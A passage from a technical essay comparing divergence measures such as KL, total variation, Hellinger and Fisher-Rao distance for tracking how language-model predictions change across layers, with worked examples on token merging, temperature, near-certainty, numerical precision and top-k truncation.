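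Relabelling means permuting the tokens in the same way in both predictions. All the measures compared so far ignore it, apart from rank-based ones that break ties by token number. The drawback is that none of these measures takes account of what a token means. Many tokenizers have one token for "Paris" and another for " Paris" with a space in front. Suppose a prediction gives "Paris" 0.60, " Paris" 0.10, "Rome" 0.10 and the rest of the vocabulary 0.20. One layer might swap the probabilities of "Paris" and " Paris", and another might swap those of "Paris" and "Rome". Only the second swap changes the answer, but exchanging the labels " Paris" and "Rome" turns one swap into the other, so a measure that ignores labels must give both the same value. Total variation, for instance, is 0.50 for each.

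### Merging and splitting tokens

A researcher who regards "Paris" and " Paris" as the same answer can add their probabilities before measuring. Merging only discards detail, so it should never increase the measured difference between two predictions. For most of the measures, this follows from the data-processing inequality.

The inequality concerns stochastic maps. A stochastic map T sends each token i to an outcome j with some fixed probability T_ji, and the probabilities for each token sum to 1. Merging is one such map, and replacing tokens at random with typing errors would be another. If the same map acts on both distributions, then

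D(Tp, Tq) ≤ D(p, q)

for every measure D that belongs to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(p, q) = Σ q_i f(p_i / q_i)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL(p‖q), ½|t − 1| gives total variation, and ½(√t − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also in the family. Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distance are not, but both rise and fall with squared Hellinger distance, so the inequality holds for them too.

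A measure of this kind never grows when two tokens are merged. If tokens 1 and 2 become one, the new ratio (p_1 + p_2)/(q_1 + q_2) is the average of the two old ratios, weighted by q_1 and q_2. A convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function, so the merged term is never more than the sum of the two old terms. If the two old ratios are equal, the merged term equals that sum. This happens when the two tokens have the same proportions in both predictions, so splitting one token in the same fixed proportions in both predictions leaves the measure unchanged.

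Both cases occur in the sharpening step. "The" and "a" have equal probabilities both before and after the step, so merging them changes none of these measures. Merging "Paris" with "Lyon" reduces total variation from 0.30 to 0.08, Hellinger distance from 0.256 to 0.127, Fisher-Rao from 0.728 to 0.360 and KL(p‖q) from 0.314 to 0.084, because the step mostly moved probability between those two cities.

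With KL it is possible to account for the difference exactly. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, use a standard identity to separate connectives such as "wait" and "thus" from the rest of a model's vocabulary. When one group of tokens is merged, it becomes

KL before merging = KL after merging + s × KL inside the group

where s is the group's total probability under p, and the last KL compares the shares of the tokens within the group. For "Paris" and "Lyon" this is 0.314 = 0.084 + 0.90 × 0.255. Someone who merges spelling variants can therefore report how much of a KL step was only a change of spelling.

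The inequality requires the same map to act on both distributions. Murphy (2026), in *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm*, meets this condition by adding random noise wherever a layer of GPT-2 small reads the residual stream. The noise turns each internal state into a distribution of states, and a multilayer perceptron that processes two such distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. Decoded predictions don't meet the condition, because the model computes the prediction at layer 21 from the vectors behind the layer 20 prediction, which hold more information than the prediction itself. The predictions for two prompts can therefore move apart with depth without violating the inequality, as they did for the ambiguous words that Scott, Pat and Liesaputra studied.

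Logit distance passes only part of the test, because it depends on how finely the tokenizer divides text. Erb and Ay (2020) proved in *The Information-Geometric Perspective of Compositional Data Analysis* that merging tokens never increases it. But splitting a token can increase it. If "the" and "a" were a single token, the logit distance of the sharpening step would be 1.54 instead of 1.68, although the pair would hold the same probability. According to Papamichalis and Ruane, splitting one token of a vocabulary of D into k equal parts can increase the distance by a factor of up to √(kD/(D + k − 1)). For a large vocabulary and a split into halves, that is an increase of up to 41%.

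The straight-line distance between two probability vectors does worse, because merging tokens can increase it. If two tokens each gain 0.15 in probability, the length of their combined change is 0.21 when they are separate and 0.30 when they are merged.

### Rescaling the logits

Users of language models often set a temperature T, and the software divides every logit by T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the prediction flatter, and one below 1 makes it sharper. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the KL(p‖q) of the sharpening step from 0.314 to 0.107 and its total variation from 0.30 to 0.225. Rank-based measures stay the same, because dividing all logits by a positive number doesn't change their order.

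Logit distance also falls, but it is divided by T, so if one step is larger than another at one temperature, it is larger at every temperature. Hilbert's projective metric, the largest value of ln(p_i/q_i) minus the smallest, has the same property. It is 2.01 for the sharpening step and half that at T = 2. Papamichalis and Ruane show that it also satisfies the data-processing inequality, so it does better on these tests than any other measure. It is still a poor choice for predictions over a real vocabulary, because it depends only on the two tokens with the most extreme ratios, and the model may practically never produce either of them.

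| Measure | Constant added to all logits | Tokens relabelled | Tokens merged | Token split in fixed proportions | Both predictions at temperature T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, Jensen-Shannon, total variation, Hellinger, Fisher-Rao | unchanged | unchanged | never grows | unchanged | changes; order of steps can change |
| Hilbert's projective metric | unchanged | unchanged | never grows | unchanged | divided by T |
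| Logit distance (centred) | unchanged | unchanged | never grows | can grow | divided by T |
| Straight-line distance between probabilities | unchanged | unchanged | can grow | can shrink | changes; order of steps can change |
| Rank-based measures | unchanged | unchanged, if ties don't depend on labels | can rise or fall | can rise or fall | unchanged |

Whether a measure should pass the temperature test depends on what it is used for. If a layer only doubles every logit, a rank-based measure gives no change. That is the right result for finding out which answer is most likely, but not for finding out how sure the model has become.

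### Does invariance single out Fisher-Rao?

Researchers who use Fisher-Rao geometry often justify it by invariance. Picozzi calls the Fisher-Rao metric the "unique canonical metric" on probability distributions, and *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) calls the Fisher information metric "the natural choice" when a model's output is a probability distribution. Such claims usually rest on Chentsov's theorem.

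Chentsov's theorem is about Riemannian metrics, which assign lengths to infinitely small changes in a distribution. The squared length is a quadratic function of the changes in probability, ds² = Σ g_ij(p) dp_i dp_j. Suppose we choose a Riemannian metric for each vocabulary size n ≥ 2, defined on all distributions that give every token a positive probability. If splitting tokens in fixed proportions, which turns a distribution over a smaller vocabulary into one over a larger vocabulary, never changes a length, then each chosen metric is the Fisher metric multiplied by a positive constant that is the same for every n.

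*The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle* (2023) gives the theorem in essentially this form, along with a version that instead requires that lengths never grow under a stochastic map. Conversely, every positive multiple of the Fisher metric has the required property, as *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) states. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) points out that the probabilities must be positive because the Fisher metric divides by them. The probabilities in decoded predictions normally are.

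The theorem singles out the Fisher metric, up to scale, among Riemannian metrics. But comparing two layers requires a number for a finite difference, which the theorem doesn't supply. To get from the Fisher metric to the Fisher-Rao distance, a researcher must also choose to measure a finite step by the shortest path between its ends. KL, total variation and squared Hellinger distance involve no such choice, and they pass the same tests. For small steps, KL and squared Hellinger reduce to the Fisher metric, up to a constant. Total variation measures a small step by a sum of absolute values, so it isn't Riemannian. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it and gives no reason to reject it.

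Invariance still leaves very many measures to choose from. Erb and Ay cite a result that, among measures that add up one term per token, the ones that never increase when tokens are merged are exactly the f-divergences. Every suitable convex function defines an f-divergence. Jukić and Titov, who use the Fisher geometry throughout, acknowledge that this geometry "does not uniquely determine the loss".

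The theorem also does little to narrow the choice of metric when the vocabulary is fixed. The only fixed-proportion splits that take n tokens to n tokens are relabellings, and many Riemannian metrics are unchanged by relabelling, including the one behind logit distance. The theorem singles out the Fisher metric by requiring consistency between vocabularies of different sizes. That requirement makes sense when merging spelling variants or comparing models with different tokenizers, but it matters much less when comparing two layers of the same model token by token.

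Cavanagh and colleagues support their argument from principle with an experiment. They took 200 customer messages to a fictional bank, made 50 single-token rewordings of each, and tested how well various distances between two wordings predicted the change in a model's next-token distribution. In Qwen3-0.6B, a distance built from the Fisher metric had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the change in output, against 0.21 for the straight-line distance between the input embeddings. It also did better, in all but one comparison, than distances based on straight lines or angles between the output probabilities. However, the test favoured the Fisher metric, because they measured the change in output by a symmetric version of KL, and the Fisher metric is the small-step approximation to KL. The result is a good reason to use the Fisher metric to predict KL when computing KL directly would take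 too much computation. It doesn't show that Fisher-Rao is preferable to KL when both predictions are already available, as they are with a lens.

Invariance is a sound argument against the straight-line distance between probabilities, and against logit distance wherever tokenisation varies. It is no reason to prefer any one of KL, total variation, Hellinger and Fisher-Rao over the others, because all four have identical entries in the table.

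### Rankings and spelling variants

Rank-based measures, by contrast, are unaffected by any change of temperature, but merging tokens can change the ranking. Suppose a model gives "Rome" 0.42, "Paris" 0.30 and " Paris" (with a leading space) 0.28. "Rome" ranks first, but merging the two spellings of Paris puts Paris first with 0.58.

If the next layer raises the probabilities of both spellings by a fifth, to 0.36 and 0.336, "Rome" is left with 0.304. The top token changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so the top-1 overlap between the layers is 0. With the spellings merged, Paris is on top before and after the layer, so the overlap is 1. Total variation is 0.116 and KL(p‖q) is 0.030 with or without merging, because the two spellings kept their proportions. A monitor that tracked only the top token would report a reversal caused entirely by the way the tokenizer stores words. It would also falsely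 report a change if the top token went from "Paris" to " Paris".

Xu found that the two most likely tokens differed only in capitalisation, a leading space or inflection in 126 of 10,240 predictions (1.2%) on web text, across ten models. This suggests that such variants are rarely the top two candidates in final predictions on ordinary text. The rate may be different in middle layers, or for prompts that ask for a single word and leave the format open.

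Measures that use probabilities also have this problem, because real variants rarely keep fixed proportions. Papamichalis and Ruane idealise a change of tokenizer as a fixed-proportion split. In practice, a layer may well determine whether the answer starts with a space, which moves probability from "Paris" to " Paris" without changing the answer. KL, total variation and the others all count that as change. Long words cause a different problem. If a tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into pieces, the next-token prediction covers only the first piece. A first piece such as "Col" could also begin "Columbia" or "Cologne", so the tokenizer has in effect merged several answers.

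One remedy is to convert predictions into a unit that all tokenizers share. To test whether models with different tokenizers agree on which contexts have similar continuations, Picozzi replaced each next-token distribution with the distribution of the first byte of the following text. (Computers store text in bytes, and a plain English letter takes one.) After this conversion, the rank correlation between the models' Fisher-Rao distances was 0.91. The conversion reduced the divergence for every pair, as the data-processing inequality requires.

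Grouping tokens by their first byte makes different vocabularies comparable, but it doesn't group answers by meaning. "Paris" and " Paris" stay separate because the first begins with the byte for P and the second with the byte for a space. " Paris" and " Rome" are merged because both begin with a space. To combine spelling variants, the researcher has to list the spellings of each answer of interest and add up their probabilities at every layer before applying any measure.

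### Small changes in the logits that change the prediction

Logit distance is easy to compute and reason about, but it can mislead. Xu's experiment shows directly how far, which depends on the weight each measure gives to each pair of tokens.

Let δ_t be the change in the logit of token t, and V the size of the vocabulary. The squared logit distance is then

D = (1/V) Σ_{t<t′} (δ_t − δ_t′)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens. Each term is the squared change in the log-odds of one pair. For small changes, KL is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Written out over pairs, that variance gives

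2 KL ≈ Σ_{t<t′} p_t p_t′ (δ_t − δ_t′)²

The two measures have the same terms but weight them differently. Logit distance gives every pair of tokens the weight 1/V, whereas KL weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities. At the start of the sharpening step, KL gives the pair "Paris" and "Lyon" a weight of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, which is 72 times the weight of "the" and "a" (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). In a vocabulary of 50,000, nearly all pairs are of tokens the model would hardly ever choose, and those pairs dominate logit distance.

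Xu illustrates this with "She poured the milk into the", where a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of 1/2 each. Raising one logit by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and a KL of about ε²/2. The same change to the logits of two implausible words gives the same D but a KL of almost zero.

The experiment tested whether such cases matter in real models. Xu used ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, two Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.1 model. He used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to rank the directions in which a model's final vector can move by how much they change the logits, then took the 5% with the smallest effect. For each of 1,024 web documents, he replaced the vector's component along those directions with its average over 512 other documents. For comparison, he made changes of equal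 length along randomly chosen directions.

The squared logit distance of these changes was only 0.09 to 0.29 times that of the random ones. Even so, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions was on average several times that of the random changes in every model, for instance 3.5 times in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% under random changes. But the KL was larger than under random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra drop in the model's accuracy in predicting the text.

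Xu traced the effect to the two most probable tokens. The directions that barely move the vocabulary as a whole account for a large share of the difference between these two tokens, several times the 5% expected by chance. Movement along those directions can therefore change whether "cup" or "glass" is more probable while leaving almost all other log-odds unchanged.

Temperature provided a further check. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal, so the pair weights in KL approach those in logit distance, and the excess should disappear. At T = 0.5 the KL of the selected changes was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of the random ones, but at T = 8 the excess was gone and the ratio was 0.09 to 0.30, almost the same as for squared logit distance. Raising the temperature therefore reversed the order of the same two changes to the same vector, which is why the table lists KL as a measure under which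 temperature can change the order of steps.

The choice of measure mattered in practice when Xu compressed the unembedding by removing directions. Removing the 20% that move the logits least increased the average loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token) by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing a random 20% did. Ranking the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction avoided this extra loss.

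Xu made all of these changes artificially, and only to the vector after the last layer. The pair weights hold for any two predictions that are close together, including two decoded with a logit lens from adjacent layers. Xu didn't test whether real layers often change the vector along the directions that logit distance underweights.

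## What happens when the model is already nearly certain?

Once a model gives "Paris" 99% of the probability, the next layer can add at most one percentage point, so any further sharpening produces only a small total variation. KL and Fisher-Rao distance can be much larger for this change than for a shift of the same size between two evenly matched answers, because both give extra weight to changes at improbable tokens.

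With only two tokens in play, at probabilities p and 1 − p, the Fisher rule for small steps becomes

ds² = dp²/p + dp²/(1 − p) = dp² / (p(1 − p))

When two tokens share all the probability, moving a small amount dp from one to the other adds dp/√(p(1 − p)) to the Fisher-Rao length, where p is the probability of either token. This is 2 dp when the tokens are equally likely, about 10 dp when the less likely token has 1%, and about 100 dp when it has 0.01%.

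The Fisher rule gives a rare token a lot of weight per unit of probability but little per unit of logit. Raising the token's logit by a small amount δ raises its probability p by about pδ, and the rule divides the square of that change by p, which gives pδ². This is consistent with the pair weights that Xu uses, under which improbable tokens hardly count, because those weights apply to changes in logits.

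### The same shift at an even split and near certainty

Suppose one layer changes the probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon" from 0.5 each to 0.5099 and 0.4901, and another changes them from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001. Both layers move 0.0099 of probability from "Lyon" to "Paris". The last row of the table shows a further hundredfold fall in the probability of "Lyon". As before, p is the earlier prediction and q is the later one.

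| Probability of "Lyon" | Total variation | Fisher-Rao | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.4901 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 → 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.180 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 4.62 |
| 0.0001 → 0.000001 | 0.000099 | 0.018 | 0.00036 | 0.000094 | 4.61 |

Near certainty, the same shift has a Fisher-Rao distance nine times as large and a KL divergence 48 or 185 times as large, depending on the order of the two distributions. Rank-based measures show no change in any row because "Paris" always ranks first.

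Fisher-Rao distance is a compromise between absolute and relative change. For a rare token, total variation follows the probability itself, Fisher-Rao follows roughly twice its square root, and the log-odds follow its logarithm. Each hundredfold fall in probability therefore changes the log-odds by about the same amount, but covers a tenth of the Fisher-Rao distance of the previous fall. If a rival token starts at 1%, the Fisher-Rao distance to complete certainty is 0.200, and the fall to 0.01% covers 0.180 of it. The Fisher metric is undefined at a probability of zero, but *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) points out that the distance extends continuously to that point.

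Jukić and Titov argue that the extra sensitivity is desirable because suppressing an alternative can remove it for practical purposes while barely changing the raw probabilities. The counterargument is that both layers prevent the same number of "Lyon" replies, 9,900 each over a million samples. If every such reply does the same harm, total variation is the right measure.

The ratio matters more when a single occurrence is enough to do damage. Over 1,000 samples, a token with a 1% chance almost certainly appears at least once, while one with a 0.01% chance has about a 10% chance of appearing. With an even split, "Lyon" is practically certain to appear both before and after the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries for which a harmful response turned up only after 10,000 or more samples, and language models answer billions of queries a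 day. But if the software always picks the top token, neither layer changes the output.

None of these measures depends on what a token means, so someone worried about a particular token is better off tracking its log-odds directly.

### When two confident predictions disagree

A different problem arises when a layer replaces one confident answer with another. Suppose the layer swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon", and the less likely answer has a probability of 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%.

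| Left for the losing answer | Total variation | Hellinger | Fisher-Rao | Jensen-Shannon | KL, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.895 | 2.74 | 0.637 | 4.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.990 | 3.10 | 0.692 | 9.21 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999998 | 0.999 | 3.14 | 0.693 | 13.82 |
| Upper limit | 1 | 1 | 3.14 | 0.693 | none |

The bounded measures are already close to their maximum values in the first row. From the first row to the second, KL doubles, while Fisher-Rao rises by 13% and total variation by 2%.

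This saturation does no harm when the goal is to find out whether the answer changed. It even helps, because KL here depends almost entirely on the probability closest to zero, and a tenfold error in that probability shifts KL by 2.3 nats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares predictions for prompts with and without cues to a user's identity, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL because a word may be likely in one condition and almost impossible in the other, which can make KL arbitrarily large. In the high-divergence cases the paper inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the bounded measure still reflected meaningful words.

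Jukić and Titov likewise treat the flattening as an advantage in training. A KL loss pulled harder on their model as its overlap with the teacher fell, while a Hellinger loss gives little weight to tokens the model hardly supports. But flattening loses information needed to compare two reversals. Any bounded measure gives almost the same value for a reversal at 99% and one at 99.99%, and only KL or the log-odds shows the difference in confidence.

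#### Saturation with many possible outcomes

The Hellinger distance can also saturate when neither distribution is confident. Quinn, Clement and colleagues showed this in *Visualizing probabilistic models* (2018) with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. They sampled 12,000 settings of the magnetic field and coupling, and placed the resulting distributions on a sphere by taking square roots of the probabilities. They compared a 2-by-2 grid, which has 16 possible configurations, with a 4-by-4 grid, which has 65,536. On the larger grid, the points wrapped further around the sphere and became harder to tell apart by distance. In the limit of an infinitely large grid, every pair of distinct distributions sits at a right angle, so all distances are equal.

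The larger grid has somewhat more configurations than GPT-2 has tokens, but a large vocabulary doesn't cause saturation by itself. Two predictions that both give "Paris" 0.99 have an affinity of at least 0.99, however many other tokens there are. Saturation becomes likely when two predictions spread their probability over different tokens, as can happen in early layers, or when the comparison covers whole passages. If 50 independent positions each had an affinity of 0.9345, as in the earlier sharpening step, their joint affinity would be 0.034 and their Hellinger distance 0.98. With 100 positions, the distance would be 0.999.

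Quinn and colleagues derive a remedy, the negative logarithm of the affinity, which is the Bhattacharyya distance up to a scale factor. It has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the number of positions. In the reversal above, it rises from 1.61 to 3.91 as the losing answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%.

The drawback is that two steps can add up to less than the direct distance. The direct distance for the 1% reversal is 1.61, but going through an even split takes two steps of 0.26, for a total of 0.52. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) note in *Information geometry of multiparameter models* that the sum of KL in the two directions has the same defect.

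### One per cent of the probability moves within the tail

Suppose "Paris" stays at 0.99 while the remaining 0.01 moves from one set of rare tokens to a completely separate set. Total variation is 0.01. The affinity is 0.99, so the Hellinger distance is 0.10 and the Fisher-Rao distance is 0.283. A shift between two leading answers from an even split to 0.64 and 0.36 has about the same Fisher-Rao distance, though it matters much more to someone interested in the model's answer.

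KL has no upper limit here, but it grows slowly. The tokens that lose probability would have to become about 10⁴³ times less probable to contribute 1 to KL(p‖q). The Fisher-Rao value will therefore often be more misleading on its own scale.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives a reason to expect that much of the low-probability tail is noise. The training loss grows without limit as the probability of a word that actually occurs approaches zero, so the model learns to leave some probability on words that don't fit. These small amounts can add up. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), 198,432 of Gemma-2B's tokens never exceeded a probability of 0.00001 in 1,000 samples. If each had a probability of 0.000001, together they would hold about 20% of the total probability.

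The tail can also carry information about a model's internal state. Nielsen and others (2025) showed that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL while their internal representations differ greatly, because the differences can be concentrated on outcomes with almost no probability. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result with experiments on synthetic data and images, in which student models were trained to imitate a teacher. Students that matched the teacher's logits preserved more of the concepts readable from its internal state than students trained with KL. This supports using logit distance to compare internal states, but it gives no reason to count the tail when the question is which answer the model favours.

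### Rounding errors

When the model is nearly certain, numerical precision can matter as much as the choice of measure. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so 0.9999 rounds to 1. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a probability below half of that rounds to 0.

KL is also sensitive to small errors when two predictions are nearly the same, because its terms are then much larger than their sum and nearly cancel. For the even-split step, the two terms of KL(p‖q) are −0.009803 and 0.009999, and their sum is 0.000196. A 1% error in either term changes the result by about half.

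In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use for this work. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 16,384 tokens of text and compared it with copies that store their weights in fewer bits. For one 8-bit copy, PyTorch's standard KL function in FP16 returned a negative value at 30% of positions and an average that was 19% too low. Another PyTorch function returned infinity at 98% of positions because about 38% of the probabilities had rounded to zero.

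They then reduced the precision of one layer at a time and ranked the model's 28 layers by the resulting KL. The true values were between 0.00004 and 0.00026. The standard function in FP16 put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order, and functions using bfloat16 got up to 158 wrong. The most common configuration still selected the right layers to protect, so the practical damage was smaller than these counts suggest. The test measured the effect of changing weights rather than the steps between decoded predictions, but the arithmetic is the same.

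Setting negative values to zero hides the error without removing it. Yang and colleagues instead compute KL from the logits and rearrange the sum:

KL(p‖q) = Σ (p_i ln(p_i/q_i) − p_i + q_i)

The extra terms add up to zero, so they don't change the total, but they make every item in the sum at least zero. In the even-split example, the two items are 0.000097 and 0.000099, so no large terms have to cancel. The method works from differences between logits and never subtracts two rounded probabilities. It matched a high-precision reference at every position. Fixing the KL function alone didn't help much. With rounded FP16 probabilities as input, at least 97% of positions in the two 8-bit copies were still off by 1% or more.

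Greater numerical accuracy takes more memory and time. Storing 35 predictions over 150,000 tokens as 64-bit numbers takes 42 megabytes per position, and most of the repaired functions that Yang and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 5.9 times as long as the originals.

Fisher-Rao has the same weakness if it is computed as 2 arccos(affinity). In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest affinity below 1 gives a distance of 0.0007, so smaller steps are lost. Computing H² as the sum of ½(√p_i − √q_i)² and then FR as 4 arcsin(H/√2) avoids this.

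No formula can recover precision lost in running the model. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the 22-layer TinyLlama-1.1B in bfloat16 and FP16. The distance between the two versions of the internal state grew from 0.002 at the first layer to 0.93 at the last, though the relative error stayed below 1.3%. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of running the same model that should give identical outputs, and found a true KL of 0.0011 between them in bfloat16. The even-split step has a KL of 0.0002, so in bfloat16 a difference that small could come from how the model was run. This is only a rough guide to the smallest trustworthy step, because adjacent layers in a single run share many of their errors.

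### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Keeping only the top k tokens of each prediction saves memory and removes most of the noisy tail. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that in the final outputs of Qwen3-4B, the top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions. But an early layer's prediction may be spread over so many tokens that the top 15 hold very little of the probability.

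The result depends on how we treat the discarded probability. A common choice is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give an example with 12 tokens, of which they keep four. Lowering the logits of those four by the same amount raises the other eight tokens' share of the probability from 0.20 to 0.60. The KL over all 12 tokens is 0.335, but after rescaling it is zero because the proportions among the four haven't changed. The rescaled KL would therefore also be zero for a layer that halved the probability of each top token.

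Putting all the discarded tokens into a single "other" category, which *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) calls a tail bucket, is safer. In this example the bucket recovers the full 0.335, since the tail tokens kept their proportions. When 1% of the probability moves between two sets of rare tokens inside the bucket, every measure gives zero, which is correct if the tail is noise.

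This is the wrong result if the tail contains a token that matters. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, found such a case. They trained a student model to imitate two teachers, one that called software tools and one that answered directly. The direct-answer teacher gave the token that opens a tool call an average probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸. Its top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability but included that token on only 0.4% of prompts, so the student received almost no correction for overusing it. The student made unnecessary tool calls in 14.2% of cases. Adding the missing token at every position of the direct-answer examples reduced this to 3.7%, but the student also made fewer necessary calls.

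The same thing can happen between layers. Suppose a token has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸ before a layer and 0.10 after it, while all other tokens keep their relative proportions. If we keep only the top 32 tokens of the earlier prediction and rescale their probabilities, the measured change is zero, although the true KL(q‖p) is 1.34. Shen and colleagues tested keeping the top tokens of both predictions instead. On the direct-answer prompts, this took only 38 tokens on average and always included the tool-call token. Adding a bucket for the remaining tokens and a separate entry for each token of special interest loses little that matters, but the researcher must know in advance which rare tokens those are.

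Another option is to store the model's internal state instead of its probabilities and recompute the logits when needed. For Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban put the storage at 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits and 1,536 for the top 256. This suits the logit lens well because the unembedding recovers the whole prediction, although it means repeating the multiplication.

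### Smoothing and the order of KL

Smoothing prevents infinite KL values by adding a small constant to every probability and rescaling. Scott and colleagues did this in their logit-lens comparison of ambiguous words, and *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses a constant of 10⁻⁸. However, the KL value can depend heavily on the constant. Suppose the 1% tail consists of 100 tokens with probability 0.0001 each, and all of these probabilities fall to a stored value of zero. KL(p‖q) is then 0.09 with a constant of 10⁻⁸ and 0.18 with a constant of 10⁻¹².

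A large constant also distorts the probabilities of rare tokens, which may matter to some readers. Adding 10⁻⁸, for example, makes a token at 10⁻⁹ eleven times as probable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses a similar choice in scoring estimates of rare failures, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. Its rule of thumb is to divide the smallest probability of interest by 100, then by the largest expected error factor. For a probability of 10⁻⁹ and errors of up to a hundredfold, that gives a constant of 10⁻¹³. If the logits are available, smoothing is usually unnecessary because the zeros come from rounding.

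The skew divergence is a gentler form of smoothing that mixes a little of the first distribution into the second before computing KL. Lee proposed it for estimating the probabilities of unseen word combinations, according to *Quantum Skew Divergence* (2013). If the first distribution makes up 1% of the mixture, the result can't exceed ln 100, or 4.61. For the two confident reversals at 1% and 0.01%, the skew divergence is 3.83 and 4.59, while KL is 4.50 and 9.21. Like KL, it depends on the order of the distributions, but the analyst's choice of share sets its upper limit.

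Choosing the order of the two predictions in KL can reduce the need for smoothing. KL(q‖p) puts the later prediction first. If "Paris" starts at 0.99, further sharpening cannot raise this measure above 0.0101. It therefore suits someone who wants to ignore sharpening near certainty but notice a token that rises from almost nothing. For the token that rose to 0.10, KL(q‖p) is 1.34, while KL(p‖q) is only 0.11. Detecting an answer that a layer almost eliminates requires KL(p‖q), which puts the earlier prediction first.

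The same choice of which distribution to put first in KL arises when comparing a layer with the final output. *Lngram* (2026), a study of a memory component for language models, puts the output first. When the output is nearly certain, KL in this order is almost the same as the cross-entropy of the top token, which ignores how the layer divides the remaining probability among other tokens. Suppose the output gives "Paris" 0.99 and "Lyon" 0.01, and a middle layer gives "Paris" 0.05. KL is 2.91 if the layer gives "Lyon" the other 0.95, and 2.98 if it spreads that 0.95 evenly over a thousand tokens including "Lyon", so KL barely distinguishes a confident wrong answer from general uncertainty. Putting the layer first weights the abandoned answer by the probability the layer gave it, but also includes all the noise from tokens that the output has nearly ruled out.

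## Can the changes made by successive layers be added up?

A 34-layer model takes 34 steps at each position. Adding up the changes could show which of two prompts changes the prediction more, or what share of the change happens in the last five layers. However, the total is hard to interpret unless the measure behaves like a distance. KL divergence doesn't, and that objection led to the addendum to *interpreting GPT*.

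### Why a total needs the triangle inequality

A distance has to meet three conditions, which Crooks (2007), in *Measuring thermodynamic length*, lists. It is never negative, and zero only between identical points. It is the same in both directions. And going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly, which is the triangle inequality:

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c)

The triangle inequality guarantees that the changes across successive layers add up to at least the distance between the first and last predictions. Any excess measures how far the predictions strayed from a shortest route. If a measure doesn't satisfy the inequality, the total can be smaller than the direct difference, in which case it can't be interpreted as the length of a path.

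Suppose only "Paris" and "Lyon" are in play, and two layers lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.50 to 0.25 and then to 0.10.

| Measure | First step | Second step | Sum of steps | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.236 | 0.511 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0.524 | 0.404 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Hellinger | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.327 | 0.325 |

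The sums use unrounded steps. The KL steps add up to less than half of the direct KL, and KL taken in the other order doesn't add up either. Total variation and Fisher-Rao add exactly here because there are only two tokens and the probability of "Paris" falls at every step. The Hellinger steps add up to slightly more than the direct distance because Hellinger measures straight chords through the sphere, and the two short chords are together longer than the single long one.

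KL fails to add up even with two tokens. In that case, the sum of KL in both directions equals the change in a token's probability times the change in its log-odds. Both steps change the log-odds by ln 3, so they contribute 0.25 × ln 3 and 0.15 × ln 3, or 0.439 together. Comparing the start and end directly gives 0.40 × 2 ln 3, or 0.879, which is twice as much. Squared distances also fail to add up. Someone who walks 3 km and then 4 km in the same direction has covered 7 km, but 9 + 16 is 25, while 7 squared is 49. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) uses an inequality consistent with this comparison, which is that the squared Hellinger distance is never more than half the KL.

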